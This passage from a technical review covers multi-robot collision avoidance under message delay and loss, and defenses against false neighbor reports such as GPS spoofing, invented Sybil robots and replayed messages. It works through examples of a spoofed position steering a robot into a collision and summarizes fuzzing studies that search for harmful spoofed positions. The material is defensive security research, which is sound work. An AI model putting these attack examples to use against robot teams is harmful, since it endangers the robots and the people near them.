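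They first simulated constant delays of 0.1 to 2 s without loss. Robots collided under the earlier version of the coordinator, which ignores delay, but not under the new version. They then combined 20% loss with random delays of up to 2 s on two maps, and the robots passed through more than 150,000 critical sections.

| Copies of each command (from the formula) | Upper bound on collisions per critical section | Measured, map 1 | Measured, map 2 |
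|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99% | 0.038% | 0.049% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.031% | 0.044% |

The measured rates are far below the bounds because a lost order to yield causes a collision only if both robots reach the crossing at about the same time. The rates still amount to one collision per 2,000 to 3,200 critical sections, which would be unacceptable in a busy warehouse. The team also ran preliminary tests with two real robots.

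### Compared with reactive shields

| | Robust MADER | Coordinator | Reactive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | A proposal and a committed trajectory per planning round | Frequent state reports and repeated commands | Frequent short state messages |
| Effect of delay | Longer wait before each new trajectory | Earlier decisions about precedence | Wider margin or prediction |
| Central computer | None | Required | None |
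| Unplanned motion | Other drones must receive a new trajectory | Slowing or stopping on the path is safe | Robot reacts to the next message or measurement |

A trajectory contains more data than a single state, but drones send trajectories less often, so which method uses less bandwidth depends on the planning rate and the length of the trajectories. *LEARN* (2025), which describes a learned navigation policy for very small drones that exchange only their states, suggests without testing it that sharing long trajectories becomes much less reliable when communication is poor. Phillips and colleagues have their drones broadcast reachable sets, so each receiver doesn't have to calculate them for every neighbor.

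Reactive shields also respond much faster. In Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme's forest tests, Wang and colleagues' barrier certificates took about 2 ms per calculation, while Robust MADER took 0.8–1.5 s. The barrier shield used sensed positions, so message delay did not affect it, and at most 1.1% of its robots collided with a teammate. But it evaluated only the next action, and at least 94% of its robots hit a tree.

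Planned motions protect a team only while the robots follow them. If a gust pushes a drone off its trajectory, the others keep avoiding its planned path instead of its actual position. Even an emergency stop can be dangerous under Robust MADER, because another drone may have planned to pass through the same point a moment later. The coordinator's robots can safely stop anywhere on their paths, because no other robot enters a shared stretch until its own limit allows it to.

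A designer can run a reactive shield underneath the planned motions, similar to the separate safety mechanism Kondo and colleagues used in their flights. The shield must be able to leave the committed trajectory, and when it does, the robot should publish its new motion immediately. Under the coordinator, the shield should try braking along the path before swerving.

### Learned policies above the protocol

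A neural network can propose trajectories, with a robot following only those that pass the protocol's checks. *PRIMER* (Kondo, Tewari and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to imitate a slow optimization-based planner and passes the network's trajectories through Robust MADER's checks. In simulations with three drones and two moving obstacles, both planners generated six candidate trajectories per round. The network needed 0.11 s per round, and every run succeeded. The planner it imitated needed 5.8 s and succeeded in only 90% of runs, because the other drones' trajectories had often changed by the time it finished. The paper reports no tests with added message delay.

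Many nominal policies output only the next velocity or acceleration, which other robots cannot check in advance. None of these studies ran such a policy on top of a commitment protocol, but their methods suggest how to do it. A program could simulate the policy for a second or two, add a stopping maneuver and publish the result as a proposal. The simulation would have to start from where the robot will be when the delay check ends, because the robot follows its old trajectory until then. If the proposal failed, the program could try a shorter part of the simulated motion, as in R3R. A policy trained without these waits might keep producing motions that fail the checks, so its training should include the protocol.

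## Guarding against false neighbor reports

The margins, predictions and protocols described so far assume that a message was true when the neighbor sent it. A neighbor's top speed limits the error in a late message, but a false message can be wrong by any amount. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots that run large AI models and the defenses against them, and finds that trust between robots has been comparatively little studied.

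### Four kinds of false report

False satellite signals can give an honest robot the wrong position, which it then reports to its neighbors. A robot can also report a false position when its own estimate is correct. A sender can report robots that do not exist, which is called a Sybil attack. An attacker can also record a genuine message and replay it later.

Authentication is the usual way to protect messages. The sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the receiver can check who sent the message and whether anyone has changed it.

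| False report | Does authentication help? | Does a finite margin help? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest robot deceived about its position | No, because the message is genuine | Only if something else limits the error |
| Robot that lies | No, if it has a valid key | No, because it can choose a larger error |
| Invented robot | Yes, if every robot needs its own key | No, because a wider margin blocks more space |
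| Replayed message | Yes, if the code also covers the time stamp | Yes, once the receiver knows the message's age |

An authenticated time stamp lets the receiver recognize a replayed message as old and either discard it or apply a margin based on its age. Without one, a message recorded 10 s ago looks new, although a neighbor driving at 1 m/s may now be 10 m from its reported position. The clocks also need protection, because drones that set them by satellite, as those of Phillips and colleagues did, could send wrong time stamps if the satellite signals were false.

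A robot deceived about its own position can do more harm than one that deliberately reports the same false position, because the deceived robot's own shield also uses it. In the crossing example, when only robot 1's shield placed robot 2 a meter too far south, h fell at 2.5 m² per second instead of the permitted 1. If robot 2's shield uses the same false position, robot 2 turns away from robot 1 by only 18° instead of 31°, and h falls at 2.8 m² per second.

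### A correct shield that causes a collision

A false report can cause a collision that would not have happened without the shield. Suppose the robots touch when their centers are 0.8 m apart, and the shield enforces a minimum center-to-center distance of D = 1 m. Robot 1 starts at (0, 0) and drives east at 1 m/s. Robot 2 is parked at (2, −1.2), so robot 1 will pass 1.2 m from it. Robot 1 takes full responsibility for avoiding robot 2, with γ = 5 per second. With correct data, its shield leaves the straight course unchanged.

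Now robot 2 reports that it is at (2, 0.5), which is 1.7 m north of its true position. The reported position lies north of robot 1's course, so the shield steers robot 1 south, toward where robot 2 actually is.

| Time | Distance to the reported position | True distance | Motion of robot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.06 m | 2.33 m | Drives straight |
| 0.91 s | 1.20 m | 1.62 m | Starts to turn south |
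| 1.50 s | 1.01 m | 1.28 m | Curves around the reported position |
| 2.17 s | 1.00 m | 0.80 m | Touches robot 2 |

The shield solves its program correctly at every step, and the h it calculates never becomes negative. Enforcing a 2 m separation would not help, because robot 1 would curve farther south and still hit robot 2. To cover the error, the shield would have to keep robot 1 0.8 + 1.7 = 2.5 m away from the reported position, and a lying neighbor could then falsify its position by more.

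### An invented robot in a doorway

A false report of a nonexistent robot can make the shield stop real robots where there is nothing to hit. Suppose a message places an invented robot in the middle of a doorway 2 m wide. A real robot with a radius of 0.4 m can move its center at most 0.6 m to either side of the middle, so it cannot keep the required distance of D = 1 m from the reported position. The shield therefore stops it in front of the empty doorway. At this value of D, a single invented robot can close any doorway narrower than 2.8 m. If the designer raises D to 1.5 m as a precaution, that limit rises to 3.8 m.

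The rules for silent neighbors can make this worse. An invented robot may send one message and then go silent. A shield that reserves everywhere a silent robot could reach would then keep a growing disc clear, and one that relies on the braking rule would keep a fixed disc clear indefinitely. The shield cannot safely remove a robot from its list of neighbors afterwards, so it is safer to check the robot's identity before adding it.

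Invented robots can also contribute to real collisions. If one appears close to a real neighbor, the constraints for avoiding the two may conflict. The shield of Mikołajczyk and colleagues would then loosen all neighbor constraints equally, letting the robot come closer to the real neighbor to avoid the invented one. A designer can reduce this danger by having the solver first loosen the constraints that are based only on messages, and then those based on the robot's own sensors.

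### Swarms with one deceived drone

In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) studied how far the effects of one false position can spread. In their simulations, one drone received false satellite positions, 5 or 10 m off to one side, and reported them to the others. No one interfered with the messages themselves.

The drones followed flocking rules rather than using shields with hard constraints. These rules calculate a separate velocity for each goal (reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping the group together) and add the velocities together. When the deceived drone moved out of place, the rule for keeping the group together pulled other drones after it. If that pull was stronger than the push away from a known obstacle, even a drone with correct position data could fly into the obstacle.

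Yao and colleagues tested two flocking rules. The first, which they call the Vicsek algorithm, had already controlled 30 real drones in flight. In their tests, it guided a swarm past one obstacle to a destination 233.5 m away. The second, the Olfati-Saber algorithm, guided a swarm through a 300 m square with 14 obstacles. Neither rule caused a collision when all positions were correct.

Yao and colleagues wrote two fuzzing tools to find harmful false positions. Such tools run a program repeatedly with different inputs to make it fail. SwarmFuzzGraph models how the drones influence each other as a network and uses it to choose which drone to deceive. SwarmFuzzBinary compares how each drone passes an obstacle with and without the false positions. If the drone changes sides, an intermediate case may cause a collision, so the tool searches for one. The table shows the share of 100 missions in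 which SwarmFuzzBinary found a failure.

| Drones | Vicsek, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

The averages are 60.2% for the Vicsek algorithm and 86.5% for the Olfati-Saber algorithm. SwarmFuzzGraph found failures in 48.8% of missions with the Vicsek algorithm and in none with the Olfati-Saber algorithm. Larger swarms were easier to disrupt because they flew closer together.

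These rates measure how often a deliberate search found a failure. With five drones and a 10 m error, random choices of drones and timing found a failure in 8% of Vicsek missions, while each tool found one in 49%. A drone that stopped making progress also counted as a failure. The simulations left out wind and other disturbances, and the obstacles stayed in the same places.

The study counted only failures that affected a drone other than the deceived one. Under the Vicsek algorithm, these were collisions with the obstacle. Under the Olfati-Saber algorithm, they included collisions between two drones that both had correct position data. A shield with hard constraints should be able to prevent both kinds, since the drones involved have correct data about each other and the obstacle. It would be much less reliable at preventing collisions with the deceived drone, which the study left out. The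 study's failure rates therefore do not apply to shields.

Two other findings do apply to shields. Most detectors of false satellite signals ignore errors below 10 m, because ordinary satellite positioning can be off by that much. A shield that relied on such a detector would need a margin of about 10 m, 25 times the margin of Mikołajczyk and colleagues' drones. Detection would also have to be fast, because the harmful false signals lasted an average of 8 s under the Vicsek algorithm and only 1.15 s under the Olfati-Saber algorithm.

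Yao and colleagues add that protocols for reaching agreement despite faulty members would not help. Those protocols detect a robot that sends different reports to different neighbors, but here every drone received the same false position.

### Comparing reports with measured distances

A robot that can measure its distance to a neighbor, for example by timing a radio signal, can compare it with the distance implied by the neighbor's reported position. In the collision example, the two distances differ by 27 cm at the start. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, this difference is suspicious but not conclusive. It grows to about 43 cm after 1 s, then shrinks to zero at 1.9 s, when robot 1 is equally far from the neighbor's true and reported positions. One robot can therefore detect this false report from distance alone only during a short period.

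Measuring the neighbor's direction would reveal the false report at once, because the true and reported directions differ by 45° at the start. Measuring its distance from several places also helps. One distance leaves a circle of possible positions, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually rules one out. The observers must know their own positions, so a false satellite signal that affects the whole area can undermine the check.

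A robot can also use the measured distance r directly in its barrier. Without a direction, the shield must assume that the robot is driving straight at its neighbor, so it limits the speed |u| instead of steering. For a parked neighbor, the limit is

|u| ≤ γh / (2r)

with h = r² − D². In the collision example, robot 1 would drive straight past robot 2 and slow to 0.92 m/s at the closest point. For a moving neighbor, the neighbor's top speed has to be subtracted from the right side. The price is that a robot using this rule also has to drive slowly when it is moving away from its neighbor.

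Bi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations*, check a whole swarm at once by testing whether any set of drone positions could fit both the reports and the measured distances. If none does, at least one drone must have given a false position. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they use a relaxed version that standard software can solve efficiently. If the relaxed version has no solution, neither does the original.

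Because this test does not show which drone is lying, the method first treats both drones in a pair as suspects if their reported and measured distances differ by more than a threshold. It then adds each suspect, together with its neighbors, to the group of trusted drones, repeats the test, and clears them all if a solution exists. An honest drone next to a lying one fails this group test, so an extended version then tests the drones one at a time.

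Testing suspected drones individually matters when several drones coordinate their false reports. They can all claim to be close to an honest drone, whose distance measurements then contradict every one of their reports. A swarm that only counted contradictions would flag the honest drone. Bi and colleagues simulated such attacks in swarms of 30 drones. Across their simulations, the two versions raised the detection success rate by up to 65% against independent attackers, 55% against colluding ones and 51% against a mixture, but the alternatives used for comparison were simple, such as picking suspects at random.

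Both versions became less reliable as more drones sent false reports, because fewer trusted drones remained to compare the suspected ones with. The extended version detected more of the drones sending false reports but also wrongly flagged more of the others. The measured distances contained only small random errors, so the simulations do not cover drones that also falsify distances.

The threshold also limits how well such a check can protect a shield from false reports. Bi and colleagues set it to half the distance sensor's range, though they note that it can be adapted to the equipment. With a 10 m range, the check would accept distances wrong by up to 5 m, and the safety margin would have to cover that error. A designer should work out the largest error that can pass such a check before relying on it.

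### Radio fingerprints

The messages from invented robots all come from the same transmitter. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) uses this to detect them without secret keys, which are hard to manage when robots often join and leave. A drone with two Wi-Fi antennas turns on the spot and measures how much of a robot's signal arrives from each direction, including reflections from walls. This fingerprint depends on the transmitter's location. The method uses the ratio between the signals at the two antennas, so a sender cannot hide by changing its transmission power.

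The drone calculates two kinds of score from the fingerprints. The honesty score is close to 1 if a signal arrives from the robot's reported direction. The similarity score is close to 1 if two robots have the same fingerprint. The confidence in a robot is

honesty × (1 − similarity to robot A) × (1 − similarity to robot B) × …

For example, an honesty score of 0.9 and similarities of 0.05 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.77. If the first similarity is 0.95 instead, the confidence drops to 0.04. Gil and colleagues classify a robot as invented if its confidence is below 0.5.

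Indoor tests of the method used drones and ten ground robots, one of which sent messages posing as up to nine robots that did not exist. The table compares the method with a simpler check that uses only signal strength.

| Sender of the invented messages | Invented robots detected | Real robots wrongly flagged | Signal strength only: detected | Signal strength only: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
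| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

Reflections make the method more reliable. In a chamber that absorbs reflections, the drone could not distinguish two transmitters in almost the same direction and gave the honest robot low confidence. A 3° angle between them was enough for the drone to tell them apart. In an ordinary room, the method distinguished them even when they were exactly in line.

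Gil and colleagues applied the method to two tasks. In the first, drones positioned themselves close to the ground robots they served. When some of the reported robots were invented, the drones ended up an average of 3.77 m from their best positions without protection, and 2 cm away when the confidence scores were used as weights. In the second, a delivery drone using the method flew 12.05 m on average, compared with 10.91 m if it had known exactly which customers were real and 41.78 m if it had visited every reported customer.

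Neither task involved collision avoidance, which has stricter requirements. The direction error, including the error in reported positions, had a standard deviation of about 2.7°, or 9 cm sideways at 2 m and 47 cm at 10 m. A single observer also cannot detect a report that gives the right direction but the wrong distance. The drone needs time to turn before it can check a new neighbor, so a shield would have to treat that neighbor as real until then. Gil and colleagues suggest that fingerprints could also reveal replayed messages but did not test this.

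### Slow detection and false alarms

A shield that wrongly ignores a real robot removes the constraint that prevents a collision with it, whereas wrongly ignoring a real customer in a delivery task loses one delivery. Suppose one reported robot in 1,000 is invented, and a check detects 96.3% of invented robots but wrongly flags 3% of real ones. Among 1,000 reported robots, it would flag about one invented robot and 30 real ones, so about 97% of the flagged robots would be real.

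Requiring several failed checks in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but slows detection. The next table assumes that each robot in the team of 20 checks every other robot ten times a second, with a false alarm rate of 3% per check and independent errors. The last column shows how much closer the two crossing robots come during the wait at their full closing speed of 1.41 m/s.

| Failed checks required | Time to detect a false report | False alarms in the team | Distance closed |
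|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 114 per second | 0.14 m |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 1 every 10 s | 0.42 m |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 1 every 3 hours | 0.71 m |

Even the shortest wait uses up most of the robots' 20 cm margin. Real errors also tend to persist, for example when a shelf reflects the signal for several seconds, so waiting reduces false alarms less than the table suggests.

Since missed detections and false alarms are both unavoidable, suspicion should only make a shield more cautious. The shield can keep the constraint at the suspect's reported position and add one covering everywhere the suspect could have reached from its last verified position. In the collision example, robot 1 would then avoid both the reported position and the real robot. The gap between them is too narrow to pass through, but robot 1 can stop safely because robot 2 is parked. This rule also limits what colluding robots can achieve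 by accusing an honest one, since the others would give the accused robot more room.

### Trust at an intersection

*Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar rule to automated vehicles at an intersection without traffic lights. A roadside computer collects the vehicles' reports and tells each vehicle which others it must yield to. Normally, a vehicle needs a constraint only for the one directly ahead in its lane and the one directly before it at each point where paths meet. But if the vehicle ahead does not exist, keeping a safe distance from it does not ensure a safe distance from the next real vehicle.

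The computer therefore gives each vehicle a trust score between 0 and 1, based on four checks. Vehicles that should be able to see it must report seeing it, its first reported position must be plausible, its motion must be physically possible, and it must obey the rules of the intersection. The trust score is

τ = R / (R + P + c)

where R is the accumulated evidence for the vehicle, P is the evidence against it and c is a positive constant. Older evidence gradually loses weight. With c = 1, a vehicle with R = 9 and P = 0 has a trust score of 0.9. A violation that adds 10 to P lowers it to 0.45. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving violations much more weight than good behavior, so that a vehicle loses trust quickly and regains it slowly.

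The computer keeps the constraint for a vehicle with low trust and adds constraints for the vehicles ahead of it, up to and including the first one with high trust. For example, if vehicle 4 is following an untrusted vehicle 3, it must keep a safe distance from both vehicle 3 and the trusted vehicle 1 farther ahead. These constraints are less likely to conflict than those of a robot between two neighbors, because they all require the vehicle to stay back. The computer can also change the order in which vehicles cross to reduce the traffic jams that invented vehicles can cause.

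Evidence that involves other vehicles is weighted by their trust scores, so a vehicle with a score of 0.2 contributes a fifth of the normal weight. This makes it harder for a group of invented vehicles to vouch for each other or to accuse a real one. But vehicles that behave well for long enough can build up trust and abuse it later. The method also assumes that the roadside computer is honest and that attackers do not try to collide with other vehicles themselves.

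### Trust scores that change the barrier

Trust can also determine how quickly a shield lets two robots approach each other. In *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022), each robot adjusts γ separately for every neighbor. It uses a larger γ for neighbors it trusts, which lets it approach them more quickly.

The robot first calculates the worst motion of the neighbor that would still leave it a permitted action. It then gives the neighbor a score m between 0 and 1 for how much better its actual motion is. A second score, q, compares the neighbor's direction with the direction the robot expected. If the robot has no expectation, it can assume that the neighbor is heading straight for it. With m₀ as the desired minimum for m, the trust score is

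(m − m₀)·q if m ≥ m₀, and (m − m₀)·(1 − q) otherwise

A positive trust score raises γ over time, and a negative one lowers it. If m₀ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, a neighbor with m = 0.8 scores 0.15 and one with m = 0.2 scores −0.15.

With perfect data, changing γ does not affect the safety proof as long as the shield's program has a solution, because when h is zero the rule requires dh/dt ≥ 0 for any γ. Parwana and colleagues simulated three robots that had to pass two others on fixed paths while a sixth chased one of them. The three robots stayed close to their planned routes and reached their goals when γ was adjustable, but strayed and did not arrive when it was fixed at 0.8.

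Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, extend the method to robots that control acceleration and add a rule for changing γ that helps keep the constraints compatible. In a simulation of a car approaching a slower one, the program with fixed settings became unsolvable before the 50 s run ended, while the adjustable version remained solvable throughout. They stress that the trust score does not indicate whether a neighbor is malicious, since an honest robot may come closer only because it is avoiding a third robot.

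Both papers assume that each robot observes every other robot's state perfectly, so the trust score rates how a neighbor moves and cannot detect a false report. If the states came from messages, a robot could raise its trust score by falsely reporting considerate motion. In the original crossing example, raising γ from 1 to 2 per second would double the permitted closing speed from 0.35 to 0.71 m/s. A shield should therefore raise γ only in response to motion that its own robot has measured.

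### Outvoting liars

Robots often have to agree on a shared value, such as the group's direction of travel. If they repeatedly average their values, one robot that never changes its value can pull the whole group toward that value. A standard remedy is for each robot to discard the F highest values above its own and the F lowest below it, where F is the maximum number of robots sending false values that it should tolerate. Suppose a robot's own heading is 10° and its neighbors report 5°, 12°, 20° and 90°. With F = 1, it discards 5° and 90° and averages the rest, which gives 14°. Averaging all five would give about 27°.

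This works only if the honest robots are well enough connected that they still receive useful values after discarding some. The exact condition is hard to check for a large network, so Cavorsi, Capelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Resilience using Control Barrier Functions*, use a stricter one that is easier to calculate:

λ₂ > 4F

Here λ₂ is the algebraic connectivity, which is zero if the network is split and grows as robots gain more and stronger links. To keep λ₂ above 4F, where F is the number of liars, the shield uses the barrier function λ₂ − 4F − ε, with a small positive ε. This keeps the robots close enough together, while separate constraints prevent collisions. In this model, λ₂ cannot exceed the number of robots N, so F must be less than N/4. A team of 20 can tolerate at most four liars, and only if λ₂ stays above 16, which requires almost every robot to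 communicate with almost every other.

In 20 trials with small ground robots, one robot kept its heading value fixed at 90° but otherwise moved with the group. The average connectivity stayed above the limit, the other robots agreed on a heading, and no robot hit another robot or an obstacle. In a comparison run where the barrier only kept the network connected, two robots moved too far from the rest, discarded all the values they received and never joined the agreement.

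Cavorsi and colleagues' method protects the agreement on a heading, but its collision avoidance relies on correct positions. In the trials, a motion-capture system supplied the positions, and the lying robot falsified only its heading. The collision constraint includes a margin for delay but none for false positions.

The two goals can also conflict, because a well-connected team has to stay close together. At a large obstacle, robots that had started around one side had to turn back and follow the others around the other. In a corridor only one robot wide, the team could not meet the connectivity requirement, so Cavorsi and colleagues let it break the requirement there while still keeping a basic connection and avoiding collisions.

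Voting can help correct a robot's false report about its own position if several other robots measure that position and share their measurements, but not if no other robot has measured it. If at most F of 2F + 1 observers lie, the median of each coordinate falls within the range of the honest measurements. For example, if three observers place a neighbor at x = 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0 m, the median of 2.1 m is within that range whichever one is lying. Tolerating one liar therefore takes at least three observers with a clear view, but in a narrow corridor only the two robots directly ahead and behind may be able to see a given robot.

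## Testing on real robots and real radios

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, where the network delays and loses messages only in the ways the programmer chose. Hardware trials can reveal faults that the simulator leaves out. However, few hardware trials with delayed messages have measured collisions. Several measured whether robots stayed in radio contact or held a formation, which does not show that a shield prevents collisions.

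### Robots ordered to drive apart

*Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance with Time Delays using Control Barrier Functions* (Capelli, Fouad and colleagues, 2021) took a connectivity barrier like that of Cavorsi and colleagues from ideal simulations to three small Khepera IV robots in a 2 m × 2 m arena. The barrier is λ₂ − ε, where λ₂ is the algebraic connectivity (zero if the network is split) and ε is the lowest λ₂ the designer accepts, here 0.3. A link contributes less to λ₂ as its two robots move apart, and nothing beyond 1 m. The nominal controller commanded the robots to drive apart, so only the barrier kept them connected.

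The robots shared their relative positions over Wi-Fi, and each solved its own optimization program on board. The shared data were about 0.3 s old when a robot used them. The team stayed connected, but λ₂ fell below 0.3, which the barrier should have prevented. In a second task, where the robots spread out to cover an area, they usually lost contact altogether.

Besides delay, the real robots' limited speed and inability to drive sideways could have made λ₂ dip below the threshold, so Capelli and colleagues repeated the first task in a simulator that included these limits. λ₂ dipped below the threshold much as it had on the real robots when they added a delay of 0.1 s, but stayed close to the ideal result without it.

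Their remedy is to replace each measured distance d between two robots with

δ = d + 2v_max(τ + κ)

where v_max is the robots' top speed and τ is the delay. This assumes that both robots have been driving directly apart since the measurement. The extra time κ covers other imperfections, and Capelli and colleagues tuned it by trial. With v_max = 0.2 m/s, τ = 0.3 s and κ = 0.05 s, the correction adds 14 cm, so the barrier pulls the robots back earlier. In a run from similar starting positions, λ₂ now stayed above 0.3. Ten trials from random positions supported the result.

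The correction reduces performance somewhat. In the area task, the robots covered on average 12.7% less than the largest area possible at that threshold. In simulations with ten robots and a constant delay of 0.1 s, the lowest λ₂ of each run averaged 0.60, twice the required value, so the robots stayed closer together than necessary. Varying delays were harder to handle. When each robot had a random delay of up to 0.05 s, λ₂ fell to 0.26 in the worst run.

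A collision shield needs the opposite correction because it must assume that the robots moved closer during the delay. These robots had to stay at least 0.25 m apart, and a link failed beyond 1 m. If both barriers allowed for the delay, a pair that needed its link would have to keep its measured distance between 0.39 and 0.86 m. If τ + κ reached 0.94 s, no distance would satisfy both barriers. Capelli and colleagues corrected only the connectivity barrier, and their trials measured connectivity, not collisions. They also note that their channel lost no messages.

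### A formation with uneven delays

Old data can also make a team oscillate, because a robot steers toward where its neighbor was, overshoots, and corrects too late. *Passivity-Based Decentralized Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Delays Using Control Barrier Functions* (Notomista, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in six robots on the Robotarium that had to keep set distances from one another. The experiment added a different random delay of up to 0.333 s to each direction of each link, and the distances never settled at their set values.

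The remedy is a barrier on energy. Consider a robot with velocity v, commanded acceleration u and a friction coefficient a. Per kilogram, friction removes energy at the rate a|v|² and the controller adds it at the rate v·u. The barrier is the difference accumulated since the start:

h = ∫ (a|v|² − v·u) dt

While h is non-negative, the controller has added no more energy than friction has removed. If a is 1 per second, h is zero and the robot drives at 0.2 m/s, the controller may accelerate it in its direction of motion by at most 0.2 m/s². The robot's optimization program can also add artificial friction when this changes the command less. With this barrier, all the distances converged to their set values despite the delays.

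The constraint contains only the robot's own velocity, command and energy balance, so it works however late the neighbors' data arrive. But because it doesn't include the neighbors' positions, it would let a robot coast into one of them. Notomista and colleagues measured stability, and a team that also needs collision avoidance would have to add constraints for it.

### Quadrotors that exchange only position and velocity

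Krátký and colleagues measured the separation between three quadrotors that repeatedly changed places across a circle with a radius of 10 m. Each drone found its position with RTK GPS, a form of satellite positioning accurate to a few centimeters, and broadcast its position and velocity over ordinary Wi-Fi ten times a second. The average delay was 14 ms. No drones collided in nine flights.

| Acceleration limit | Flights | Average top speed | Smallest separation, average | Smallest separation, worst flight |
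|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s² | 2 | 13.9 m/s | 2.59 m | 1.79 m |
| 30 m/s² | 7 | 17.7 m/s | 2.61 m | 2.20 m |

The flights were fast, but the network was not a severe test. If no message was lost, neighbor data were at most about 114 ms old. In that time, a drone accelerating at 30 m/s² ends up 0.2 m from its extrapolated position, which is small compared with the controller's collision radius of 1.5 m. The flights show that the method works on this network, but not how much worse a network it could tolerate.

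The same controller's simulations give a better idea of that. With four drones and ten updates a second, the reported minimum distance was 3.5 m without added delay, 2.43 m at 50 ms, 1.36 m at 100 ms and 0.72 m at 200 ms, and the drones touch at 0.5 m. Delay had therefore removed most of the separation before the average flight came near a collision, and a count of collisions would not have shown this loss.

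The method has no formal guarantee, and the solver may relax its velocity constraints. Krátký and colleagues report that the most critical moments occur when a drone that is already accelerating at its limit to avoid one neighbor must also avoid another.

Teams that exchange whole plans have more data to send. *Reducing the Communication of Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress data, to shorten the messages between wheeled robots driving in formation. In experiments with small onboard-type computers and real wireless links, the controller worked well even where sending the full messages failed. The experiments tested formation control, but a collision shield that shares plans over the same radio would face the same limit on traffic.

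### DMPC-Swarm: planning over a wireless mesh

*DMPC-Swarm* (*Autonomous Robots*, 2025) flew up to 16 nano-quadcopters using model predictive control, which plans a short motion by optimization, carries out the beginning of it and then plans again. These palm-sized drones cannot carry a computer powerful enough for this, so several computers on the ground do the planning. A low-power wireless mesh, in which devices relay one another's messages, connects the computers with the drones. The system's proof of collision avoidance covers delayed and lost messages.

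Gräfe, Eickhoff and Trimpe (2022), in *Event-triggered and distributed model predictive control for guaranteed collision avoidance*, describe an earlier version of the scheme. It works in rounds of 333 ms:

1. For 100 ms, the drones send their states and the ground computers send the plans they have just made. The network delivers every message to every device.
2. Each computer ranks the drones by how urgently they need a new plan. A drone moves up the list if it is far from its target or has kept its old plan for a long time, and down if other drones block its way.
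3. The first computer plans for the drone at the top of the list, the second computer for the next drone, and so on. They have 233 ms for this.
4. The new plans take effect in a later round, after the computers have sent them out. All other drones continue with their old plans.

In this method, called event-triggered planning, a drone gets a new plan only when it needs one. The computers don't have to negotiate, since they all calculate the same ranking from the same data. In simulations with 25 drones, ten computers were enough, which saved 60% of the traffic and computing power compared with one computer per drone. Using fewer computers also led to fewer deadlocks. Across teams of 15 to 25 drones, 98.5% reached their targets under this ranking, compared with 92.7% when the computers took the drones in turn.

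To prevent collisions, a computer compares the previous plans of each pair of drones at a series of future moments. For each moment, it places a dividing plane midway between the two planned positions. Each drone's new plan must stay on that drone's side, at least half the required separation from the plane. The old plans also meet this condition, so the pair is safe whether one drone, both or neither gets a new plan. Every plan ends with the drone hovering, so a drone that gets no new plan for a while stops in a safe place.

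The drones also move between the moments that the computer checks. If each can move at most 5 cm in that interval, the planner has to keep them 0.7 m apart at the checked moments to guarantee 0.6 m throughout. The proof treats the drones as linear systems that follow their plans exactly, so a real team needs a further allowance for tracking errors.

The 2022 proof also assumes that no message is lost. Suppose drone A never receives its new plan and continues with the old one. Plans made in the same round remain safe, because they stay clear of A's old plan too. But in the next round, the computers place their planes using the new plan, which A is not flying, and may send another drone across A's path. A computer that misses messages may also rank the drones differently from the others, so that two computers plan for the same drone. A planner can guard against the first problem by keeping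 other drones clear of both of A's plans until A confirms which one it is flying, as Robust MADER does.

Gräfe and colleagues flew six real nano-quadcopters, but one desktop computer simulated the network and did the planning. They saw no dangerous maneuvers, though these flights could not have revealed a problem with the radio. *DMPC-Swarm* addresses this limitation by running the computation on several physical devices connected by a real mesh. Its proof and hardware trial match more closely than those of the other studies here, because the proof allows for the faults that the radio produces. This evidence applies to motions that a team plans in advance, so a reactive shield on top of a learned policy would need its own test.

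According to Ecosyste.ms' *dmpc-swarm* page, the published code includes firmware for the drones and their radio chip, the planning software, and a software-in-the-loop simulation, which runs the real control software with simulated drones. Before flying, another team could use such a simulation to replay message losses recorded in its own building.

### How a test setup can hide the fault

A trial can use real robots and still leave out the fault it is supposed to test. The table compares four of the trials.

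| Trial | Path of the neighbor data | Source of delay | Source of positions | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capelli and colleagues, 3 ground robots | Wi-Fi and a software hub | Natural, about 0.3 s | Motion capture | Connectivity |
| Notomista and colleagues, 6 ground robots | The Robotarium's server | Injected, 0–0.333 s | Overhead camera | Stability of a formation |
| Krátký and colleagues, 3 quadrotors | Wi-Fi | Natural, 14 ms on average | RTK GPS | Separation |
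| Gräfe and colleagues, 6 nano-quadcopters | A network simulated on one computer | Simulated | Motion capture | Ability to fly the planned paths |

Motion capture uses cameras around a room to track markers on the robots, typically to within a millimeter and more than a hundred times a second. It measures all positions on one map and timestamps them with one clock. In a warehouse, each robot estimates its own position, and two robots' maps may disagree by several centimeters. A trial with motion capture doesn't include these errors, so the whole safety margin can absorb delay. If the motion-capture system also sends each robot the others' positions, the neighbor data never pass through the radio under test.

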